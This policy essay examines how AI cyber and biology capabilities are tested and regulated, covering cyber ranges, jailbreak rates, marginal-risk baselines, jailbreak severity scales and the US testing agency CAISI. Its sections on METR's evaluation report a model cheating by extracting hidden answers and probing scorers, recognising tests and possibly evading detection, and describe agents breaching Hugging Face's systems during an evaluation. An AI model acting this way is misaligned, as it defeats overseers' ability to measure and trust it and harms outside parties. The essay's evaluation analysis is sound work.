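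Even the difficulty of the range is uncertain. The April post estimates that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. UK AISI's research paper on the ranges, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimates 14 hours.

UK AISI says its cyber ranges leave out several obstacles to a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. The network has no active defenders or the usual defensive software, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks once it has access, but UK AISI cannot say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. A later UK AISI post on open-weight models lists the same gaps.

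Adding defenders to a test can greatly reduce an AI attacker's success. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared results on several ranges with and without AI defenders. Without defenders, the attacker achieved 41% to 100% of its objectives, depending on the range. With them, it achieved 0% to 55%. On one military exercise, it took over all 16 machines without defenders and none with them.

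The quality of the defender also mattered. On a simulated business network, a strong defending model slowed the attack by a factor of three and cut the number of machines the attacker took over by 45%. A smaller model spotted the attacker ten times faster but then locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Most of these researchers work for security companies, so an independent replication would be useful.

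UK AISI has also tried AI models on a copy of one of its own systems, with the same detection tools and defences as the live version. It reports that every model found something worth fixing. This test is more realistic than a practice range, but a model that can find a flaw in a defended system can't necessarily exploit it without anyone noticing.

A range also measures what a model can do by itself, not how much it helps a person. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial designed to measure that help, which UK AISI commissioned and which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had AI tools for a series of hacking challenges and half did not. The trial also compared people at different skill levels, which matters because the person a government worries about may be a mediocre hacker rather than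 a beginner.

Older cyber tests have become so easy that they no longer separate the best models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. But according to UK AISI, both models succeed nearly every time on even the longest tasks in its suite of narrow cyber challenges. A regulator can therefore conclude little from their equal scores. The same is true of the comparison with weaker models in the Fable 5 dispute.

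### Attacks on the safeguards

Benchmarks, trials and ranges often leave the safeguards out, and the evidence on how well safeguards work conflicts too.

Testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 before its launch. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants, who were novices using other models from 2025, reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use biology despite the safeguards. These findings are compatible because the models were different, the novices were describing their own experience, and the information they needed may have been far less sensitive than what Anthropic's testers sought.

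In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI reports that in automated tests, its open-weight model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These are averages over many kinds of harm. An average of 88.9% could mean that the model sometimes complies with harmful requests on every subject, or that it refuses nearly all of them except on one subject, where it always complies. The difference matters to a regulator worried about that one subject.

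An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 11.1% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 69% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a request will often refuse a rewording of it, but a determined attacker will still have a better than 11.1% chance of succeeding at least once. Since Beam's parameters are public, users can also try to train the refusals out of it.

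Expert red-teaming is the better test of what a determined attacker could do, because the testers adapt to what they find. It is less useful for predicting how often ordinary users will succeed by accident, since most of them are not experts.

### How hard the testers try

Testers can get very different results from the same model depending on elicitation, the effort they make to bring out its best performance. A simple way to improve elicitation is to let the model use more computation. Testers usually limit this computation by setting a maximum number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

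In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far larger inference compute budgets than usual and found, in work for UK AISI, that the effect on scores varied greatly between tests. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on a set of hard mathematics problems and on an exam of expert knowledge, but by only 0.3 points on a medical benchmark and on one of the two software benchmarks.

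On short hacking challenges, the scores of all ten models were still rising at the largest budget, 50 million tokens. A model that fails a hacking test at a smaller budget may therefore have failed only because it ran out of tokens. In its paper on its ranges, UK AISI likewise reported gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which takes money but no particular skill.

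Low token budgets can still be useful. UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its narrow cyber tasks so it can compare models over time. Without the limit, it says, models succeed so often that it can't calculate how long a task they can handle. It acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do, so a regulator would be wrong to treat the resulting figures as the most a model could achieve.

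The right budget depends on which attacker the regulator has in mind. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that high-budget results are informative about well-funded attackers, and low-budget results about people with fewer resources. Newer models tend to gain more from large budgets, so a test that keeps the same small budget may increasingly understate what the best models can do.

Testers can also give a model too much help. In one condition, McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was correct and let them try again. On the expert-knowledge exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't give a model that kind of feedback. This is less of a problem for tests of hacking, where an attacker can often see whether an attack has worked, than for tests of biology, where finding out may take days of lab work.

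### What counts as a success

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR reports its results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon under three rules:

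- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours.

All three figures come from one set of attempts, and the largest is more than twenty times the smallest. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably.

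METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. This is a reasonable judgement, but part of the evidence for it came from the company under evaluation. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

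Whether cheating should count as failure depends on what the test is for. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the software work, so METR's usual rule makes sense when testing that ability. But some of the cheating was itself a kind of hacking, because the model hid exploits in its submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Someone worried about cyberattacks should not treat that as simple failure. They also should not read 270 hours as a measure of hacking skill, since METR did not design the tasks for that.

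Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that their agents sometimes looked up write-ups of the exercises. A test designer would count this as cheating, although a real attacker would look up anything that helped.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. The model might hold back on a dangerous task or follow rules it would break elsewhere, which would make it look safer than it is. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which also reasoned about METR's evaluation environment. Testers therefore can't assume that a model is unaware of being tested, although METR's observation doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol held anything back.

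METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because if OpenAI and METR could catch the cheating, they could probably also catch something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. METR says it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

A clean result could mean either that the model is safe or that it is good at passing tests. METR thinks that ordinary testing before release cannot distinguish the two, and that testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

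### What an incident can show

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was running them through a cyber evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents were supposed to be isolated and that their actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

The Hugging Face breach was direct evidence that AI agents could break into a working company's systems, and that they would do so without anyone choosing the target. UK AISI's ranges could not settle the first point because they were built for an AI to attack. A range can't test the second point well either, because its designers have already decided what the model should attack.

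For estimating how often something will happen, an incident is much worse evidence than a test. Testers know how many times they ran a test, so they can report, for example, 3 successes in 10 attempts. Nobody has a comparable count of how often agents could have broken into a company but didn't, or broke in unnoticed. It can also take time to work out who was responsible for an incident. According to OpenAI's report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't find until 20 July that its agents were the likely cause.

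The breach also doesn't show how much these models would help a human attacker, since no human was using them to attack Hugging Face. It doesn't show what the public could get from them either, because the agents were running inside OpenAI's own evaluation.

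## Compared with what is a capability dangerous?

Anthropic has an internal test in which a model tries to exploit a program's flaws and take full control of how it runs. Mythos succeeded in 6% of attempts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Among popular open-weight models, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI succeeded in 4%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded. Mythos appears to offer attackers something they cannot download when it is compared with Kimi K3, but only a small advantage when it is compared with GLM-5.3.

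Any estimate of marginal risk depends on the baseline, and the industry has no agreed way to choose one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this "baselining challenge" an open question that common practices among developers might help resolve.

### What attackers already have

Hong and colleagues used the internet alone as the baseline for their laboratory trial. That is sensible for testing whether AI in general has made novices more dangerous, but poor for deciding whether to withdraw a particular model, because people who lose that model still have the others. A search engine alone is an even weaker baseline, especially in cybersecurity, where attackers also have vulnerability scanners, public collections of attack code, and fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it breaks.

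A model's marginal risk can fall to zero when the baseline is a rival AI model. The latest models score well above the virology result that made o3 alarming in 2025. A new model with o3's score would be as capable in virology as o3 was, but would add little to what people can already get.

The baseline should be what users can extract from existing models, because a rival model that knows the answer but reliably refuses to give it doesn't help an attacker. How much users can extract varies a great deal between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by FAR.AI, describes the same attacks on four frontier models, which produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two least secure models and none for the two most secure. An attacker will choose the model with the weakest safeguards that is still good enough for the job, so that model's safeguards matter more to the baseline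 than the average model's do.

The right baseline also depends on who is deciding. A developer has to take its rivals' products as given because it cannot withdraw them, but a government may be able to restrict several products at once. When Anthropic argued that other models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, two of its examples were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. American companies sell both models, so the Commerce Department could presumably have restricted them as well. Kimi K2.7 was a better example for Anthropic because no American order could take back the copies. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* points out that the model is openly available, so attackers could already have used it for this kind of work.

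### From open-weight models to every release

Researchers developed the idea of marginal risk in an argument about open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed that anyone who claims such a model is dangerous should go through six steps:

1. Identify the threat.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
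4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They found that most of the studies they reviewed left out some of these steps, and concluded that the research was not good enough to show how much risk open models added.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, used similar reasoning in its July 2024 report. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence in case that changed. Raman and colleagues note that the agency also called for the government to maintain a portfolio of risk cases and thresholds for these models.

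The NTIA judged the models of 2024, so its finding is weak evidence about those of 2026. The comparison has also reversed since 2024, when people asked whether open models added anything to web searches and closed models. Now open models are good enough that developers of closed models can cite them as the baseline. If a downloadable model already has a capability, withdrawing a closed model will not keep that capability from attackers.

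### Can weaker models do what Mythos does?

People disagree about how good the open models are. mtslive's *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* notes that the Wall Street Journal ran an article headlined "China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity" and that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi newsletter, promptly denied it.

The claim has since become more plausible. In late September, according to Tom's Hardware, CAISI reported that GLM-5.3 could fully automate exploits at a level similar to Mythos. Anthropic then compared the two models itself on ExploitBench, in which models try to write working attacks on Google Chrome. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 runs and Mythos in 56. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time.

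Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has called for more regulation of AI, so it may benefit from portraying an open Chinese model as dangerous. But the result undercuts Anthropic's claims about how far ahead its own model is, which makes the result somewhat more credible. The comparison covers writing exploits, so it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 could carry out a whole attack on a company's network as well as Mythos can.

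Sceptics can also test a developer's claims by giving weaker models the code in which a stronger model found a flaw. This takes little effort, but it can easily overstate the weaker model's ability. A tester who already knows where the flaw is may show the model only the relevant function, when much of the difficulty lay in finding that function among millions of lines of code. A model that reports a flaw in everything it reads will also report the real one. A fair comparison would give both models the whole program, include repaired code, and count false alarms.

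Anthropic's comparison over Fable 5 was a much easier test, since Amazon's flaws were simple.

### A scale for jailbreaks

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for developers and governments to use in judging jailbreaks, with marginal risk as the central criterion. It had started work on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access to a Mythos-class model so they can repair software. Amazon was therefore helping to write a standard that would apply to findings like its own.

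Jailbreaks need grading because every model probably has some. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof doesn't establish how hard the successful prompts are to find or how much they unlock, but it supports Anthropic's argument that the mere existence of a jailbreak can't justify a recall.

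The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor works out the level as follows:

1. Score the capability gain, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. If the score is 0, stop: the finding is CJS-0.
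2. Score the breadth, which is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
3. Score the ease of weaponisation, which is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. Score the discoverability. A public technique gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.
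5. Add the four scores and convert the total into a level from 0 to 4.
6. Raise the level if the total seems to understate the danger. The assessor may not lower it.

A jailbreak may be given a higher level if, for example, the developer can't fix it soon or it becomes much worse when combined with another. Anthropic's example for the top of the scale (CJS-4) is a publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, and its example for the bottom (CJS-0) is a textbook database attack taken from common tutorials (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

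Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. Suppose someone had jailbroken an AI model that month and gotten it to find the flaw, when no other tool or model could. The capability gain would be large, so the assessor would go on to score the other axes. If the jailbreak worked only on Log4Shell, it would get 0 for breadth, which would hold down the total. But the assessor could then raise the level, because Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find, critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

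Suppose someone uses a jailbreak to get the same answer from a model today. Every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0 and the assessor stops at CJS-0, even if the jailbreak is public and works on the first try. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, and only the baseline has changed.

The stop rule would also have decided the Fable 5 dispute in Anthropic's favour, at least on Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic's first outline of the scale, in a passage quoted by Resilient Cyber, counted "other, weaker AI models" among existing tools. Weaker models had reproduced Amazon's results, so the capability gain would be 0. This doesn't make the rule wrong, but Anthropic is not a neutral author, having just been through such a dispute. Techzine agrees with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor but still describes the company as bidding to write a rulebook for the whole industry.

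A more serious problem is that an assessor could give a technique a zero because testers demonstrated it only on an easy flaw. The scale gives sensible results only if testers also try the technique on hard tasks before anyone scores it.

Adding the scores can also mislead. A technique that is public, easy and broad but adds very little capability can get a higher total than a secret, narrow one that produces expert-level attacks. The power to raise a level partly remedies this, but it makes the result depend on the assessor's judgement, which a numerical scale is supposed to limit.

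Resilient Cyber also objects that the scale ignores where the model is running. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of a model that can change a company's live systems. Older scores for software flaws had a similar weakness, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using them to set federal repair deadlines. Resilient Cyber further objects that the companies whose models are being assessed would own the standard. It would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a software-security organisation that is developing its own scoring system. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project, but the concern about ownership is still reasonable.

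The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar scale in November. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, calls the two scales strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the new one. The new scale scores four components from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Capability gain limits the final rating, and its baseline also moves. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

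The Forum gives the top mark for capability gain when the jailbroken model can do about as much as the same model without safeguards. This is an improvement because testers have to try the technique on difficult tasks before they can award or rule out that mark. In the Fable 5 dispute, this standard would have directed attention to how much of Mythos's capability the bypass unlocked.

### Risk that rises one release at a time

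If regulators judge each model against the last, risk can rise a long way without any release failing the test. Suppose a regulator objects only to a model that completes at least 10 percentage points more of a set of attack tasks than the best model already available. The best model completes 10%, and each new release completes 8 points more than the one before. After five releases, the best model completes 50% of the tasks, and the regulator has never had grounds to object. The regulator would have objected if a developer had gone from 10% to 50% in one release.

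Competition makes this worse. Two developers can each justify a release by pointing to the other's previous release, and a developer can also point to its own earlier releases. Anthropic's comparison over Fable 5 included two of its older models.

A falling score is less reassuring than the Log4Shell example suggests. Log4Shell is less dangerous than it was in 2021 largely because defenders know about it and have tools to detect it. A capability gain can also fall to zero because a rival has released an equally dangerous model, while the flaws that both models can find remain unfixed. The score falls in both cases, but in the second case attackers are better off than before.

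Those who favor using marginal risk can reply that it correctly measures what a single decision will achieve. In the example, blocking the fifth model would leave attackers with the fourth, which completes 42% of the tasks, so the block would prevent only the last increase of 8 percentage points. It would also deprive defenders of a better tool. The total rise is a problem, but the regulator can't undo it by being strict with whoever releases last.

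This reply is right about recalls, where the decision concerns one model and the alternatives are already available. It is a much weaker defence of a rule for approving releases, because the rule sets next year's baseline, and a regulator who applies it five times is responsible for all 40 points.

One solution is to keep a second, fixed baseline, such as the tools available on a particular date, and limit the total rise since then. Another is an absolute threshold that applies regardless of what rival models can do, like the capability thresholds many developers already use. Raman and colleagues recommend both comparisons with "appropriate base cases" and thresholds with a safety margin for uncertainty.

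Absolute thresholds go out of date, though. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) observes that an advanced capability today may become commonplace defensive practice later. A threshold that nobody revises could eventually restrict tools that every security team uses. The point is correct, although the Forum's members would benefit from loose thresholds. A regulator could reasonably use an absolute threshold to decide when a new model needs protections and a marginal comparison to decide whether withdrawing an existing one would do any good. It would then relax the threshold only on evidence that defences had improved, and the release of a rival model would not count.

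### How much time a restriction buys

When open-weight models are catching up, restricting a closed model delays attackers' access to a capability but doesn't prevent it. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. A restriction could therefore delay access by roughly that long at most, counted from when a closed model first reaches the capability.

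Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so UK AISI's estimate of the lag implies that open models would reach its level between August and November. CAISI's finding about GLM-5.3, in late September, fits that range. When the export-control order was issued on 12 June, about two months of the lag had passed for Mythos Preview, but the lag had barely begun for anything that only the newer Mythos 5 could do.

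The estimate comes from two models and a particular set of tests, so the lag may differ for the next model or for a real attack. Attackers also need time and money to use an open model once it appears. According to Tom's Hardware, running GLM-5.3 at a workable level with its guardrails removed would take enormous computing power.

A delay is worth most if defenders can use the restricted model in the meantime. Suppose the model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders can repair 150 a month with it but only 20 a month without it. With access, they would repair all the flaws within seven months. If the restriction also shut them out, at least 860 would remain unrepaired by then. For its first two weeks, the June order shut defenders out of Mythos 5.

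Restricting the best model may not delay attackers at all when the flaws they exploit are already public. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of the Chinese model, could combine known flaws into a working attack for $20.40.

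## Whose expert judgement counts?

Somebody has to choose the baseline, decide whether the testers tried hard enough, and say what the result means. People claim the right to make these judgements because they ran the test, have recognised expertise, or hold the office responsible for the decision. In the Fable 5 dispute, Amazon's researchers ran the test, Katie Moussouris had the expertise, and Howard Lutnick could sign the order.

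The people who ran a test know what the model did and how hard they pushed it, but not necessarily how much the model would help an attacker. A subject-matter expert may be able to judge that, but often without seeing the raw results. Officials have the authority to weigh the harm of a wrongful restriction against the harm of a dangerous release, and no test can settle that question for them. Their authority doesn't make them right, however, about what a model can do once its safeguards are bypassed.

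### CAISI in 2026

CAISI should have brought these kinds of authority together. It is a civilian body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, Lutnick shifted its mandate in June 2025 towards national-security risks and foreign models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says many people think it has some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI.

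In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, and dropped him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The Washington Post reported, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

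His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, left CAISI after three months. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that the administration gave no reason. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July that the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, would also act as director of CAISI, and that the Commerce Department expected to name Fall's successor within weeks. It had not done so by November.

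Shortly after the executive order of 2 June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, in an article available as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The government's own testers were under instructions not to publish when members of Congress asked in June which evaluations lay behind the order on Fable 5. CAISI kept testing models and advising other agencies, and its finding about the Chinese model GLM-5.3 became public in September.

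CAISI seems to have had little to do with that order. Transformer reports that CAISI tested the model days before the shutdown and that Fall was briefed on the model's capabilities, but that this hardly affected the outcome. It attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Politico's list of the officials who first discussed the matter, which Transformer repeats, includes nobody from CAISI. Fall met Anthropic's staff the following Monday, after the models had gone offline. Transformer says CAISI was just as peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

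Transformer advocates a stronger CAISI and bases most of its account on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting, but nothing the government has published contradicts that account. Officials may have good reasons to overrule their testers, such as diplomatic harm that the testers were never asked to consider. In this case, however, outsiders cannot tell whether the officials disagreed with CAISI's findings, accepted them but acted for some other reason, or never read them.

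### How small is CAISI?

The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million and UK AISI's at almost six times that. The official figures suggest that both are right.

Congress allotted CAISI "up to $10,000,000" for fiscal year 2026, in the explanatory statement quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The higher figure adds half of a $10 million award to CAISI's predecessor from a federal technology fund. GSA announced the award in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), and IFP describes it as a loan spread over two years.

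Britain's science department allocated UK AISI £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years in its published plans (DSIT, 2025). At October's exchange rate, that is about $89 million and then $81 million a year. The Associated Press ratio corresponds to $81 million against $10 million, and Transformer's to $89 million against $15 million.

The US administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million for fiscal year 2027, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. In October the British government announced another £120 million for UK AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

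More money would pay for more tests, but nobody would have to act on the results. UK AISI can't compel anyone either, but according to Transformer it has more influence because it works closely with other parts of government, including the National Cyber Security Centre.

### The case for the security agencies

Cairncross and Bessent wanted security considerations to play a larger part in evaluating models, and there is a good argument for this. CAISI can find out whether a model writes working attacks. But it is much less likely to know which foreign groups are trying to get the model or what they can't yet do without it, and uplift and harm depend on both. The suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, for example, was a matter for intelligence agencies rather than model testers. Even IFP, which wants a much larger CAISI, says CAISI should work with the intelligence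 agencies and use classified information.

Outsiders can't check classified evidence. As a civilian agency, CAISI could share its findings with other researchers, but analysts told the Wall Street Journal that this sharing would probably stop if security agencies took more control. The National Security Agency, which now designates covered frontier models, also has its own interest, because it breaks into foreign networks and can exploit unrepaired flaws.

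The recent request that CAISI's staff report informally to a White House office has raised a similar argument. According to the Associated Press, critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June give the second view some support, because the people who mattered then were the ones the president listened to.

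Britain's experience suggests that closeness to political leaders and intelligence agencies isn't the problem by itself. Transformer notes that UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and that a former official of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director. UK AISI still publishes results that outsiders can criticise. It is much worse for an agency to report privately to the White House and publish almost nothing, because outsiders wouldn't notice if a finding was changed before it got there. So far nobody has publicly alleged that this has happened.

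### A board that changed its mind

The US government left a much better record of an earlier dispute over dangerous knowledge. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. The teams submitted their papers to Science and Nature.

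The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether journals should print two papers on H5N1 bird flu. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Peter Palese, a virologist who had helped to reconstruct the 1918 flu virus, objected in Nature that censoring such research would cost lives. In February 2012 a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva also favoured full publication, after a delay.

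The board met again at the end of March to consider revised papers, hear from the researchers and receive a classified briefing. Fouchier made clear in his new version that ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it, which many people had not understood from earlier accounts. The board also heard that knowing the mutations could help health agencies recognise a dangerous strain in the wild, and that officials had found no workable way to give the withheld details only to those who needed them. The board now voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

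Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained in a letter to the National Institutes of Health, which ran the board, that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce this result. He thought the board had heard too much from people with a stake in the research and too little from anyone who could challenge them.

His complaint is hard to judge from outside, partly because some of the evidence was classified. But he had found a real weakness, because the most important new fact about the virus came from Fouchier, who knew more about it than anyone and badly wanted to publish. Anthropic was in the same position with its comparison of models. A regulator can't ignore the party that ran the experiment, so it needs someone who doesn't share that party's interest to look at the data.

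The board changed its advice after its evidence changed, so the reversal itself was not a failure. The 12 to 6 vote showed that a third of the members were still worried about Fouchier's paper. The board's role was also only advisory, and the Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he could send his revised paper to Science. He applied under protest and received it in April.

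### Two agencies, two questions

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the WHO's cancer agency, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. Supporters and opponents of a ban could then each cite an eminent body.

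Part of the apparent conflict between IARC and EFSA arose because they were assessing different things. IARC judges hazard, meaning whether something can cause cancer at some level of exposure, and its categories describe how strong the evidence is. It puts processed meat in the same category as tobacco because it is confident that both cause cancer, even though tobacco kills far more people. EFSA had to advise on whether people could use glyphosate safely, which requires an estimate of risk at realistic doses. In 2016 a joint meeting of the WHO and the UN's food agency found that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet, which is compatible with IARC's finding.

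The distinction between hazard and risk doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because EFSA also reached a conclusion about the hazard. The two agencies used different evidence. IARC used only publicly available studies, while EFSA also used unpublished ones from the manufacturers. IARC considered studies of commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients, while EFSA assessed glyphosate alone. The agencies also interpreted some of the same animal experiments differently. Nearly a hundred scientists signed a letter taking IARC's side.

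Sometimes one institute calls an underlying AI model dangerous and another calls the product built on it safe. A minister who reads only the headlines will think the experts disagree. Before deciding which institute to believe, the minister should ask what each one tested, what it was allowed to see, and whether it was judging a capability or the chance of harm.

### Interests and access

Both glyphosate assessments had conflict-of-interest problems. Christopher Portier, who advised IARC's panel and organised the scientists' letter, later worked as a paid consultant for law firms suing over glyphosate. The German agency that drafted the European assessment had copied passages from the manufacturers' application, which it defended as normal practice. Both facts gave opponents a reason to ignore the conclusions, though neither shows that a conclusion was wrong.

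The best remedy is to let other people check the work, because who paid for a study matters much less once its data are public. In 2019 an EU court ruled that EFSA was wrong to withhold parts of the manufacturers' unpublished studies, and the EU has since passed a law requiring publication of most such studies when companies apply for approval.

AI regulators can't always publish their data safely, so they have to rely more on choosing the right people. This is difficult because so much of the expertise is in the companies. If past employment at a leading developer disqualified people, CAISI would have to do without Christiano as well as Burns. Officials usually resolve such conflicts by selling any shares in the company and staying out of decisions about it. If Burns's time at Anthropic was the only objection, the White House could have asked him to do this. His removal also gives anyone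 at Anthropic who was thinking of working for the government a reason not to.

Institutions have interests too. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, and Transformer notes that this could conflict with CAISI's concern for safety. Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to another department, such as Energy. OpenAI has lobbied for a stronger CAISI. It may value the testers' skill, but it also has a commercial reason to prefer a civilian tester it knows over security officials who might delay its releases.

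Developers also control much of the evidence. The Associated Press notes that they can limit what outside evaluators see or choose not to use them at all. Access is uneven within government as well. According to IFP, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that helps defend the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. Without access, CISA's experts had little basis for disputing Anthropic's description of the model.

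### How good are the experts' forecasts?

Even impartial experts with full access may be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected forecasts about AI and biological risk, and a few of them can now be compared with results.

A study published in 2025 questioned 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 people with outstanding records in forecasting. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but tests run for the same study suggested that OpenAI's o3 had reached it in April 2025, months after the forecasts.

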